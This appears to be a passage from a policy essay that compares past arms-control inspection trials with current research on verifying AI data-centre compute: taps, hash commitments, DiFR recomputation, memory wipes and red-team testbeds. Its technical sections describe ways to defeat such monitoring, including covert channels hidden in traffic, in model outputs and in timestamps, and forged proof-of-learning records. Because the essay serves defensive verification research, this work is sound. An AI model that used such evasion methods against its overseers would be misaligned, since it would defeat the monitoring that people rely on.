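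The present gap has lasted more than six years. Military officers usually change posts every few years, so probably few people still on the inspection teams have led a real New START inspection. A future AI inspectorate might lose people even faster, because AI companies pay senior engineers several times an international inspector's salary (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*).

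Practice inspections can preserve part of the skill. Colonel Kelley, who led one of the first American teams into the Soviet Union, called them "the single most important training tool" the agency had, according to FAS. Practice inspections had prepared people who had never inspected a missile base, and presumably could again. But in a rehearsal, colleagues play the other side and can raise only the objections they think of, whereas the Soviet objections to CargoScan came from people with a missile to protect and a delivery deadline to meet.

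## Chemical, biological and warhead inspections: trials with little later use

The American rehearsals of 1988 led to real missile inspections within three months. Governments have also rehearsed inspections for chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear warheads, in some cases for decades, but have made little use of what they learned.

### Practice inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans countries from possessing chemical weapons. The diplomats negotiating it in Geneva discussed challenge inspections, which one government could demand "anytime, anywhere" and another could not refuse. Such an inspection might take foreigners into a missile factory or a command post, where most of the secrets have nothing to do with chemical weapons.

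British officials completed six practice challenge inspections at the country's own sites in two years, according to Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament. They wanted to know whether a sensitive site could show that it had no chemical weapons without revealing its other secrets. The government also wanted the trials to help negotiators write effective rules, a minister explained in Hansard (1989).

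The early trials went badly. In *Inspections on Request*, Cooper (1990), who advised the British delegation in Geneva, recalls that hosts conceded access little by little, and that inspectors who had argued their way into a building might find it empty. This made them more suspicious, so they demanded to see more. Cooper says the hosts then changed their approach. At an air force station that stored nuclear weapons, they let the inspectors pick any 20 percent of the storage bunkers. Staff covered the sensitive features before the inspectors went in, and the inspectors had assurance that nobody had carried anything out. At a site that made parts for nuclear weapons, the hosts divided the most sensitive building into about forty zones and again offered access to 20 percent. The inspection team included a nuclear scientist but still could not work out what the building was for.

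Cooper calls this random selective access. It is a form of managed access, in which the host limits what inspectors see but must still convince them that it is complying. A host can also lock away papers, log off computers, or let inspectors check a shell's contents with X-rays or neutrons instead of opening it.

Cooper thought that letting inspectors choose the zones practically ruled out chemical weapons anywhere in the building. That is too strong. If a host keeps illegal material in *k* of 40 zones and inspectors enter 8, the chance that they miss all of it is

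*C*(40 − *k*, 8) / *C*(40, 8)

where *C*(*n*, 8) is the number of ways to choose 8 zones from *n*. Inspectors would miss material in a single zone 80 percent of the time, material in five zones about 31 percent of the time, and material in ten zones about 8 percent of the time. The method protects secrets well and would probably expose a large stockpile, but a small one has a good chance of escaping.

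Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports other lessons that a British official drew from the trials. Hosts could offer some access to every building, however sensitive. When hosts were too helpful, inspectors suspected that someone was steering them.

Other governments ran trials. France inspected one of its army ammunition depots in June 1990, and Canada used a pharmaceutical site in Quebec to see how inspections would affect business secrets. Yugoslavia and West Germany sent trial reports to the Conference on Disarmament, whose later report (1991) lists one from Iran. Britain and Germany also inspected together, according to a document list in CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*.

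The trials did not end political disagreement over inspectors' access. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) found that Britain believed even nuclear weapon stores could be inspected effectively, and that the draft treaty already included managed access. But some officials in Washington by then wanted a limited right to refuse inspections. Australia, Britain, Japan and the United States had also proposed that the host should have to approve the boundary of the area to be inspected.

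The finished convention gives the host no right to refuse. Its verification annex lets the host remove papers, shroud equipment, log off computers and ask inspectors to choose a percentage of the buildings to inspect. Cooper described almost exactly these techniques, so the trials very probably shaped the text.

### The inspection nobody has requested

The convention took effect in April 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out its inspections. Any member can request a challenge inspection, though no government ever has. If one did, the OPCW's Executive Council would have 12 hours to stop the inspection by a three-quarters majority, or 31 of its 41 members. Otherwise, the inspection could last up to 84 consecutive hours.

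Lack of practice does not explain this, since by 2002 a number of countries, including Brazil, India, Pakistan and the United States, had held trial challenge inspections. Tucker points out that the trial teams had only about ten people, and a big site could need many more. At a workshop that year, 28 experts worked through an imaginary inspection of a 700-acre chemical complex. In the scenario, the OPCW needed 30 inspectors but could find only 20 airline seats a day, and had to cut routine inspections to pay for the trip. Money and planning can solve problems like these.

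The political reasons are harder to remove. The United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States of violating it at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser asked for an inspection. Tucker mentions the need to protect intelligence sources and the fear that the accused country would demand an inspection in return. A badly run first inspection could also discredit the whole procedure, and more would depend on that inspection the longer governments waited. Some officials already worried in 2002 that the right to request an inspection would stop deterring anyone if it went unused.

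After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain suggested in official statements that Russia had an undeclared chemical weapons programme. It did not ask to inspect a Russian laboratory, although it had earlier worked out how to inspect a nuclear weapons store. According to Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Britain ran a criminal investigation and asked the OPCW to confirm which chemical the attackers had used, but never formally raised the suspected programme there as a violation.

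Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that challenge inspections go unused when a great power protects the suspected country. This fits Syria, which Russia protected. But Russia could not have blocked a challenge inspection by itself, since blocking one takes 31 votes. A protector can still harm the country that makes the accusation, and in the UN Security Council it can veto any punishment that follows.

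### Other routes into Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013 to avoid American military strikes after a sarin attack on the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. A joint mission of the OPCW and the United Nations eliminated Syria's declared stockpile in about a year. The Executive Council had told the OPCW's staff to inspect any other site that a member linked to Syria's programme, unless the Director-General thought this unwarranted or consultations resolved the matter. This power went further than the ordinary challenge inspection because the Council could not stop an inspection, but Trapp reports that nobody used it either.

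New reports of chemical attacks reached the OPCW in 2014, along with doubts about Syria's declaration. The Director-General created a Fact-Finding Mission to investigate the attacks and a Declaration Assessment Team to question Syrian officials about the declaration. Syria agreed to both, so no member had to make a formal accusation. Trapp, who worked at the OPCW for 13 years, sees this as evidence that the organisation could adapt. But its members had never negotiated rules for the two teams, so the teams' work depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support. Critics could also easily call their methods biased.

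Neither team had the job of naming the attackers. A separate joint body of the United Nations and the OPCW did that from 2015 until Russia vetoed its renewal. In June 2018, 82 OPCW members voted to give the task to the organisation's own staff, although some other members thought this in effect amended the convention. In 2020 the new OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that the OPCW's staff had never before formally accused a member of using chemical weapons.

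The OPCW's laboratory work was tested more thoroughly than these improvised teams were. Laboratories that analyse its samples must regularly pass proficiency tests, and the OPCW's own laboratory prepares control samples to go with the real ones. The organisers of such tests know the right answer, so they can measure how often a laboratory gets it wrong, but nobody has a comparable figure for challenge inspections.

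Syria's declaration remained incomplete while Bashar al-Assad held power. In August 2026, under the new government, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes this as the first such destruction since 2014. The bombs show that Assad's government had consented to inspections without fully declaring its weapons. A challenge inspection might not have found the bombs either, because the government requesting it would have needed to know where to send the inspectors.

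### Twenty-one ways to check for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspections. A ban on biological weapons is harder to verify than a ban on chemical ones because a laboratory may lawfully grow dangerous microbes, for instance to make a vaccine. The convention bans only types and quantities of microbes that have no peaceful justification.

In 1991 the convention's members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study possible verification methods. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) assesses 21 of them, including off-site methods, such as declarations, satellite pictures and monitoring of scientific publications, and on-site methods, such as interviews, audits, sampling and medical examinations. For each method, the experts considered what information it would provide, whether it could distinguish banned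 from permitted work, what it would cost, and how it would affect research and commercial secrets.

The experts agreed that no method was reliable by itself. They examined five combinations, one of which joined declarations, shared information, satellite pictures and visual inspection. Some combinations achieved more than the methods would separately, for example by showing inspectors where to look. But certain weaknesses remained in every combination, and a few combinations made them worse. The group was not asked to design an inspection system, so it described its combinations only as illustrations.

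VEREX also heard about two trial inspections, one of a large vaccine plant by Canada and the Netherlands and one of a small-scale pharmaceutical plant by Britain. All three countries reported that the inspectors' access had not compromised commercial secrets. This evidence is useful, but it comes from only two visits and from the governments that ran them. It also does not show whether the inspectors would have noticed a weapons programme.

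All the delegations accepted the final report, including the American one. FAS's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (1993) identifies the American delegation's leader as a senior verification official. The convention's members then set up another group to negotiate a binding agreement, or protocol. Dando and Whitby (2025) reprint the group's instructions, which called for measures that were reliable and cost-effective but as unintrusive as possible.

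The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. Its negotiator said the protocol would not make violations easier to detect and would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons. The United States also argued that inspections would endanger its biological defence work and companies' secrets. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) mentions only the concern about proprietary information, but the doubts about detection were just as prominent. Supporters replied that the protocol would make a secret programme riskier and more expensive to run, though it was never meant to catch every violator, and that hosts could protect their secrets through managed access.

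The little evidence from the trials about protecting secrets favours the supporters. The Americans had a better case on detection, since VEREX had found serious weaknesses in every method and had not estimated how often any combination would find a hidden programme. But the alternative to a weak protocol was no inspections at all. It is also hard to imagine a protocol that would have met both American objections, because inspectors who could see enough to find a hidden programme would usually see more secrets too.

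Negotiations on the protocol never resumed. In December 2022 the convention's members created a working group on compliance, verification and other subjects, but it had not agreed on any recommendations by the end of 2024.

### Recognising a warhead without seeing inside

Under New START, inspectors counted covered objects on a missile and did not need to prove that each was a warhead. A country had no reason to display dummies, since they would have counted against its limit. A treaty that required countries to destroy warheads would reverse this incentive, because a country could cheat by handing over a dummy and keeping the real weapon.

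Plutonium gives off gamma rays with characteristic energies, so a radiation detector can recognise it through a closed container. But a detailed measurement also reveals information about the weapon's materials and design. The host wants to keep this secret, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers from helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons.

An information barrier is supposed to solve this problem. The detector sends its measurements to a processor inside a sealed box. The processor compares them with criteria both sides have agreed on, and the box shows only a green or red light. The inspectors have to trust that the green light depends on the measurement and not on a hidden switch, while the host has to trust that the box doesn't store or transmit anything else. Once the box has measured a real warhead, it may contain secrets, so the host will not let the inspectors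 take it home and open it.

Random selection helps with this. Suppose the two countries build ten identical boxes. The inspectors choose one at random to use and take the other nine home to dismantle, before any has been near a warhead. If the host has rigged one box, the inspectors have a 90 percent chance of taking it home. But they still have to recognise the tampering. A modern processor contains far too many parts to check individually, and a small malicious change may look like ordinary circuitry. Simpler electronics are easier to check but can do less. For example, a box that detects plutonium cannot by itself distinguish a warhead from a lump of plutonium of about the right size.

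The history of warhead dismantlement verification in BPG (2012) begins with an American field test in 1967. It includes experiments on the Black Sea in 1989 and the Trilateral Initiative, on which the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked from 1996 to 2002. The initiative developed methods that included an information barrier, but the governments never used them.

### The UK–Norway exercises and the International Partnership

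In 2007 Britain and Norway began designing an information barrier together. According to Mykkeltveit (2012), they wanted it to be robust, simple and fairly cheap. Inspectors would use it to check whether a sealed container held an item covered by the treaty, then track the container until the host had dismantled the weapon.

The two countries also practised the inspection itself. The UK government describes an imaginary agreement under which a nuclear power invites a country without nuclear weapons to watch it dismantle one class of warhead. Norway played the nuclear power, "Torland", and Britain played the inspecting country, "Luvania". Because Britain, the real nuclear power, did the inspecting, the Norwegians could not learn British weapon secrets by accident. The British team made a preparatory visit in 2008 and returned in June 2009 to monitor the dismantling of a mock weapon. The UK-Norway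 Initiative (2010) reported the lessons to a conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members. In 2010 the countries swapped roles, and the Norwegians made a preparatory visit to a British site to see how its safety and security rules would affect an inspection.

The exercises showed that a country without nuclear weapons can take part in this work without breaking the treaty. They could not show that the method would recognise a real warhead, because none was used. Tracking a container also proves little if it held a dummy at the start. Specialists call this the initialisation problem, and it is why they need an information barrier. Norway and the United Kingdom were still submitting research on dismantlement in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015).

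Britain and the United States ran their own dismantlement exercise in 2010 and 2011. FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, which summarises a later paper by two Los Alamos scientists, reports that events in the exercise could easily disrupt participants' confidence in the process. The participants were allies playing roles, and real adversaries would presumably lose confidence faster.

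The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), which the United States helped to launch in 2014, includes countries with and without nuclear weapons. It divides dismantlement into 14 steps and examines what inspectors would need at each. IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* concludes that "tough challenges remain" but that suitable technologies and procedures should make monitored dismantlement possible. A walkthrough is good for finding missing steps, but it cannot show whether anyone could defeat the equipment. A smaller group that includes Britain and Norway held a field exercise called LETTERPRESS at a British air base in 2017, according to NTI, an American organisation that works with the Partnership.

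Rival nuclear powers have still not agreed to rely on any information barrier. Each side would have to trust chips that the other could have altered, and designing them jointly only partly removes that suspicion. Some engineers working on AI verification are therefore looking for designs that need no mutually trusted chips.

### What stood in the way

Better inspection techniques would have made little difference for chemical weapons. The OPCW had a treaty, trained inspectors and a procedure that several countries had practised, and it lacked only a government willing to request an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that an AI treaty should let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. This is a sensible response to what happened in Syria and would remove one obstacle, but the host country would still have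 to let inspectors in. Governments would also have to agree on the trigger in advance, knowing that false alarms would send inspectors into their own data centres.

Technical and political problems are harder to separate for biological weapons. In 2001 both sides argued about how well inspections would work, but neither had a measured detection rate. A trial in which the host hid a mock weapons programme in a vaccine plant could have provided one. The result might not have changed the American decision, given American worries about secrets, but it would have shown whether the doubts about detection were justified.

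The technical problem with verifying warheads is real, but without a treaty it is hard to say how serious it is. No agreement has required inspectors to confirm that an object is a warhead, so no government has had to decide whether an imperfect information barrier is good enough. Engineers can keep finding possible attacks indefinitely. Soviet officials also had serious objections to the American X-ray scanner at Votkinsk in 1990, but the two sides settled them within a month, with a treaty in force and finished missiles waiting at the factory gate.

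## Building and testing monitoring equipment for AI data centres

Like the developers of warhead inspections, engineers who build monitoring equipment for AI have no treaty to design it for. But their equipment is easier to test, because they can set up a few servers, break the rules on purpose and count how often the equipment detects the violations. Researchers have already completed one full round of proposing a verification method, defeating it and redesigning it.

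### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) proposed a way for developers to show that they had done the computing needed to train a model. The developer would save the model's weights at intervals during training and record the data used in between. A verifier could then load one saved copy, repeat the recorded steps and see whether they led to the next copy. Ideally, this check would require less computation than the training, and keeping the record would hardly slow the training.

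Two computers that repeat the same training step rarely get exactly the same numbers, so the check needs a tolerance. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the rule. A record is valid if, for every step *i*,

*d*(*θ*ᵢ₊₁, *g*(*θ*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)) ≤ *ε*

Here *θ*ᵢ is the saved set of weights, *x*ᵢ is the data, *g* is the training procedure and *d* measures the distance between two sets of weights. The verifier accepts any difference up to *ε*.

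Other researchers soon defeated the method. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites papers from 2022 and 2023 which showed that a dishonest developer could use few resources to produce false records that passed the check. One of these papers concluded that a proper repair would first require a better theory of how training works.

This failure did little harm, since it happened in published papers and no government was relying on the method. It exposed two general problems. The prover wrote the whole record with nobody watching while the work ran, and a tolerance wide enough to allow honest differences also leaves some room for forgery. Newer designs still recompute a sample of the declared work, but they use separate equipment to lock the record while the work is running. Other researchers are trying to shrink the tolerance.

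### Taps, hashes and recomputation

Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, has published several of these designs with various co-authors. The designs start with network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable. Taps are ordinary equipment, and the German stock exchange uses them to monitor trading. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that taps on the cables between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01 percent to the cost of the building and its equipment. Taps on the much busier cables between the chips would add roughly 0.2 to 1.5 percent.

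Sending the verifier everything the taps copy would reveal the prover's secrets, including customers' conversations and perhaps the model itself. The taps therefore send only hashes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a different one, so the verifier can tell later whether the prover has altered the data. The verifier can't practically work backwards from the hash to read the data. Engineers call a hash used this way a hash commitment.

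Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, follows one user's question through the whole system:

1. The question enters a monitored group of servers through a tapped cable, and the model's answer leaves through the same cable, mixed with all the other traffic.
2. The tap calculates hashes of the traffic and sends them out through an optical fibre. A splitter in the fibre gives the prover and the verifier identical copies.
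3. The prover calculates the hashes again from its own copy of the traffic. If they match, the prover knows that the tap sent the right hashes and no extra data.
4. The prover stores the traffic and writes a manifest, which states what each stretch of it contained.
5. At any later date, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and challenges the prover to produce the data behind them.
6. The prover puts the data into an isolated group of computers inside its own facility. Some of these computers belong to the prover and some to the verifier. Each side's computers check the data against the hashes, then run the declared model on the recorded question to see whether it gives the recorded answer.
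7. Software on both sides checks whether the work was allowed, for instance whether the model was on an approved list. The two sides' computers must agree before any result leaves, and if all is well the result is just the list of hashes that passed.

Each government relies on its own chips and monitors what the other's chips send out, so neither has to trust the other's chips. The monitoring uses fibre splitters that both governments can inspect. A simple splitter is two strands of glass fused together and has no electronics where anything could be hidden. Information barriers for warheads had problems because both sides had to trust the same device.

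The weak point is traffic that looks normal but carries a hidden message, which a prover could use to smuggle out the results of secret work done inside the data centre. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya and four co-authors designed a gateway to prevent this. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet that a sender could fill freely, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no signal. Some of the overwritten parts must be random to keep the connection secure, but whoever chose the random numbers could hide a message in them. So the prover and the verifier each commit to a number, then both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines the two.

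The gateway cannot clean the model's answers without changing what customers receive. A model can often answer the same question in slightly different ways, and a prover could use that variation to send out hidden data. The co-authors estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This rate is far too high, and is the main reason the design depends on better recomputation.

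The gateway existed only on paper and in simulation when the design was published in April 2026. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, because other engineers have built similar traffic-cleaning devices that run at 100 gigabits per second. The gateway's designers expect a small team to take a few months to build a demonstration device, and they ask specialists in computer and physical security to attack the design.

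### Keeping the evidence and learning from faults

Taps collect evidence without analysing it, so verifiers can improve the analysis later. A verifier who writes better software in two years can use it to challenge and re-examine old records. Cankaya points out that a cheat would therefore have to guess what future software might find. Seismologists gained a similar ability to re-examine old data when stations began to send full recordings instead of measurements.

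The prover must keep everything that went into a hash, because nobody can reproduce the hash if even a few characters are missing. Data centres don't normally store the routing information attached to each packet, so the gateway hashes only the contents. The agreement would also have to specify how long the prover must keep its records. Governments may want a short period, since a rival with unlimited time could search their past work for mistakes as well as violations. Better software can't recover data that never passed through a tap.

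The verifier also has to learn to tell innocent faults from cheating. When a hash doesn't match, the cause may be cheating, a software bug, or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in a chip. If the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, false alarms will soon wreck the agreement, but if it always accepts "malfunction" as an excuse, a cheater will use that excuse to hide violations. Cankaya concludes that the parties must test the system beforehand to find the typical false alarms and their causes. They also need an agreed procedure in which the prover discloses more and more until the cause is clear.

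*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* uses failure rates from the training of Meta's Llama 3 model to estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. At Votkinsk, the two governments spent weeks on a dispute over one X-ray scanner. Diplomats could not handle so many faults that way. Most faults would have to be sorted automatically, using error rates that engineers had measured in advance.

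Some faults have already been found in designs on paper. In Cankaya's research note on taps, the tap stamped the time on each record. The later system overview drops this because the last digits of a timestamp can carry hidden information that nobody can check. Instead, the prover and the verifier each note the time when the hashes arrive. Cankaya published the overview as a draft, with lists of questions for experts, to attract such corrections. Publishing a draft is a cheap way to find mistakes, but only those that readers can spot without building anything.

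### DiFR: checking answers that never quite repeat

Recomputation is complicated because a model does not always give the same answer to the same question. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a large model the same input 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different outputs. Computers round off numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly changes the total. That order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other users the server is handling.

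DiFR separates these innocent differences from real ones. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position it gives every possible token a score, adds a random number to each score, and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. If the prover discloses the seed, the verifier can generate the same random numbers and should nearly always pick the same token. In the experiments, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. When they don't match, the verifier calculates

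*gap* = *highest total in the verifier's run* − *total of the prover's token in the verifier's run*

Suppose the verifier's run gives "river" a total of 5.30 and "stream" 5.25, and the prover recorded "stream". Rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.05. If the prover instead recorded "piano", with a total of 2.10, rounding is unlikely to explain the gap of 3.20.

A single token is weak evidence, so the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold based on honest runs. Karvonen and colleagues ran three models, with 8 to 30 billion weights each, on different chips and with different software, and measured how much the honest results varied. They then changed one setting at a time and counted how many tokens they needed to detect the change, while keeping false alarms to 1 percent.

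| Change from the declared set-up | Tokens needed to detect it |
|---|---|
| Model weights rounded to 4 bits, which makes the model cheaper to run | About 300 |
| The model's working memory rounded to 8 bits | Usually 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Randomness setting of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand at most for the two smaller models. Not reliable for the largest when the honest runs came from mixed chips |

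The same small change in the randomness setting became detectable in the largest model when the prover and verifier used the same chips and software. A second version of the method compares a compressed record of the model's internal calculations instead of its words. This version detected the 4-bit rounding after two tokens, but it requires the prover to save extra data while the model runs.

This is much better evidence than governments had for most of the inspection methods they argued about, because the experimenters knew the right answer every time. They also tried a simple way of disguising a changed model. An older, simpler test then did little better than guessing, but DiFR still worked.

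Their experiment also shows that someone has to decide which differences count as innocent. When one widely used software package ran the largest model honestly, its results differed from the reference by about as much as the 8-bit rounding did. Karvonen and colleagues left that package out of their main honest group because including it would have made the threshold too lenient to catch the rounding. They say this choice is up to the user. The parties to a treaty would have to negotiate it, and a government whose laboratories used that package would probably want it included.

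The changes in the table are shortcuts that a company might take to save money. A state that breaks an AI agreement would be more likely to train a secret model, which DiFR doesn't directly detect. DiFR can confirm that the declared model produced the recorded answers, which limits how much hidden information they can carry. The estimate of 40 megabits per second already assumes a check of this kind, so the check will have to be stricter.

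The best option may be to eliminate the differences. Recent software makes the calculations give identical results as long as the chips and settings stay the same. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released such software in 2026 for a leading model, supposedly with very little loss of speed. If other developers adopt it, a verifier could demand an exact match, which would leave no tolerance for a forger to exploit. An agreement would then have to require developers to use the software, or at least to log every setting that affects the result.

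### Overhead and leaked secrets

The verifier's computers sit inside the prover's facility and have to read the prover's data to repeat the work, so critics worry that they could leak it. Strict limits on outgoing data protect large secrets well. At 1,000 bits per second, a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take about 250 years to leak. But a ten-page description of a new training method contains only about 240,000 bits and would leak in four minutes, and a customer's private conversation could leak about as quickly.

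In Cankaya's design, the prover watches everything that leaves and resends it through its own equipment, so a leak would need a signal that the prover overlooked. A verifier's computer could still leak one bit of information by deliberately reporting a fault. Cankaya suggests an agreed limit on the number of faults, beyond which the prover may demand an investigation.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually avoid the problem. They prove mathematically that a computation was done correctly and reveal nothing else about the data, so the verifier's computers would not need to read the prover's secrets. But they are extremely slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, or about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. Since a verifier checks only a small sample, even this may be practical one day, and Cankaya keeps zero-knowledge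 proofs as a backup plan.

Critics also question how much the monitoring would slow down lawful work. Cankaya thinks the extra hardware should cost less than 10 percent of what it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. The taps seem likely to meet that target. The burden of making every calculation repeatable is less certain because it depends on each company's software. Some developers who chose to do this got good results, but other companies might not.

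Another objection is that recomputation can show that a program produced the recorded output, but not whether the program counts as training. A list of approved models and programs avoids most of this difficulty, though someone still has to decide what goes on it. The verifier then only has to check that the prover used something on the list.

### Wiping a computer's memory

Taps catch data on its way out, but a prover could also let forbidden work build up inside the servers. Regular memory wipes would limit this by destroying any half-trained model. The prover does the wiping, so the verifier needs proof that nothing survived.

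Inspectors can't see what data a memory chip holds, so the verifier has to rely on the fact that a full memory has no room for other data.

*Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, describes an experiment based on this idea. The verifier sends a starting number, from which the prover's machine calculates enough further numbers to fill its whole memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows very little time to reply. Each number depends on a long chain of earlier ones, so a machine that had deleted some to make room for other data couldn't recalculate them before the deadline. All the memory has to be full at once, or the prover could move its data from one device to another ahead of the wipe.

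The deadline determines how long the chains must be. Amodo assumed a reply time of one millisecond, in which its processor could calculate 40,900 numbers. Replacing a missing number therefore had to take more than 40,900 steps, and Amodo chose 65,536.

Amodo's first published results were wrong because they left out part of the security requirement, that the verifier should use only numbers that are hard to recalculate. Amodo corrected the post and disclosed the correction. To meet the full requirement, a machine has to calculate many more numbers than it finally stores, in one case about 2,000 times as many. Filling 130 gibibytes this way would have taken 61 hours. Amodo then divided the memory into chunks and filled them in parallel, which cut the estimate to 43 minutes for a whole tray of Nvidia's GB200 system, not counting its disks.

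Including the disks raises the estimated wiping time to more than 24 hours. Amodo filled a one-terabyte disk with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second. The disk slowed sharply after about 12 gibibytes, and filling it took about an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, a system with 15 terabytes of disks would take around a day. This estimate is a projection from one disk and assumes that the disks are filled one after another. Filling them in parallel might be much faster, and Amodo plans to investigate this.

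The amount of memory that would escape the wipe is less clear. One commentator took the results to mean that more than 100 terabytes in a rack would stay unwiped, a figure that seems to refer mainly to disks. Amodo expects to leave less than one gibibyte unwiped once it has a minimal operating system for wiping.

One of the people who had proposed memory wipes for an AI agreement replied with a redesign. The racks that run models would contain no disks and, after each wipe, would reload an approved model from storage elsewhere in the building. If a daily wipe then took 43 minutes, the servers would lose about 3 percent of their working time, whereas a daily wipe of 24 hours would leave no time for work. The verifier would have to monitor the cables between the racks and the storage, since the prover could otherwise save secret work to the storage. Amodo also had yet to work out how long the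 questions asked after filling the memory would take, and how to wipe the network switches, which have their own memory.

### The Amodo pilot and the state of the field

Amodo is also building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It announced the pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, after leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development. Amodo cites the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment as an inspiration. The announcement gives no results.

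Tapping the network and repeating the computation each work separately, but the combination is still worth testing. Karvonen and colleagues had clean records of every question, answer and seed, whereas a tap produces mixed packets from many users. The pilot should show whether engineers can reassemble these packets accurately enough to repeat the computation.

Amodo also publishes the *Verification SitRep*, a status report on the field. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the report finds significant progress on the algorithms but grades most of the work of turning them into a usable system as "not on track". That work includes securing the recomputation servers, physical security, and ways to ensure that taps are properly installed. Red-teaming of recomputation had not started. Both companies sell or seek support for this kind of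 work, so they have an interest in pointing out the gaps. But the gateway's designers ask for the same tests, and proof-of-learning also looked sound until people attacked it.

### The Lucid testbed

Lucid Computing, a startup, wants to fill part of this gap within 18 months. It is installing monitoring equipment on two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, at a government-funded research institute in Europe. The servers will run the institute's real work while a red team tries to defeat the equipment. The project starts with three claims that a data centre might make about its chips:

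| Claim | Evidence | Numerical or other target |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | An identity built into the server's hardware, which auditors match to a place | Detect any unauthorised move |
| How the prover uses them | A signed list of jobs, compared with power and network readings | Estimate compute from power use to within 10 percent, and detect network traffic above an approved limit |
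| Which model is loaded | A signed report from a protected area of the chip | No separate target |

Lucid also promises to fix every flaw the red team finds that is rated "high" or "critical" on the usual scale for software vulnerabilities.

The division of labour is the best part of the plan. Lucid builds and repairs the equipment, but the institute decides how to attack it, and Lucid does not see the test plan in advance. Before testing begins, the two agree on publication rules that require them to publish failures as well as successes. Ringdal recommended a similar separation between operators and evaluators for the nuclear test network. The American missile inspectors' rehearsals in 1988 apparently had no red team.

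The targets are less demanding than they look. A weak red team would make it easy to keep the promise to repair serious flaws, because it would find few of them. A 10 percent error in estimated compute equals the work of fewer than two chips when there are 16, but in a data centre with 100,000 chips it would equal the work of 10,000, enough to hide a large project. Random errors would partly cancel out over time, but a constant error would not, as American seismologists learned from their readings of Soviet nuclear tests.

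Lucid's first design also differs from Cankaya's in the evidence it collects. It records measurements of the network traffic but never copies or keeps the full contents. This better protects the prover's secrets, but it leaves a verifier much less to re-examine later with improved software. The design also relies on protected areas inside commercial chips, which Cankaya doubts rival governments would trust. Lucid says it can swap in other kinds of evidence, and it plans to develop recomputation for the red team to attack as well. Testing both approaches against the same attackers would be useful.

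Lucid says the result will not be "a treaty-grade verification stack", and that the equipment can't show what happens on undeclared chips. The equipment can measure and limit hidden signals but not eliminate them. Nobody has worked out how to go from two servers to a hundred thousand chips, and Lucid expects the hardest part to be the number of devices and the need to confirm that each one is correctly installed. At eight chips per server, a hundred thousand chips means 12,500 servers. If installers made a mistake on one server in a thousand, about a dozen would have faulty monitoring, and the verifier would not know which.

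## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Monitoring equipment can show what chips are doing, but an AI agreement may also need people who read a developer's internal records, question its staff and judge whether its reports are accurate. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, began letting small teams of outside evaluators do this in their offices. These arrangements differ from treaty inspections because the companies consent to them, choose the evaluators and can withdraw access, and no rival government takes part. They are still probably the closest anyone has come to practising inspections of an AI developer.

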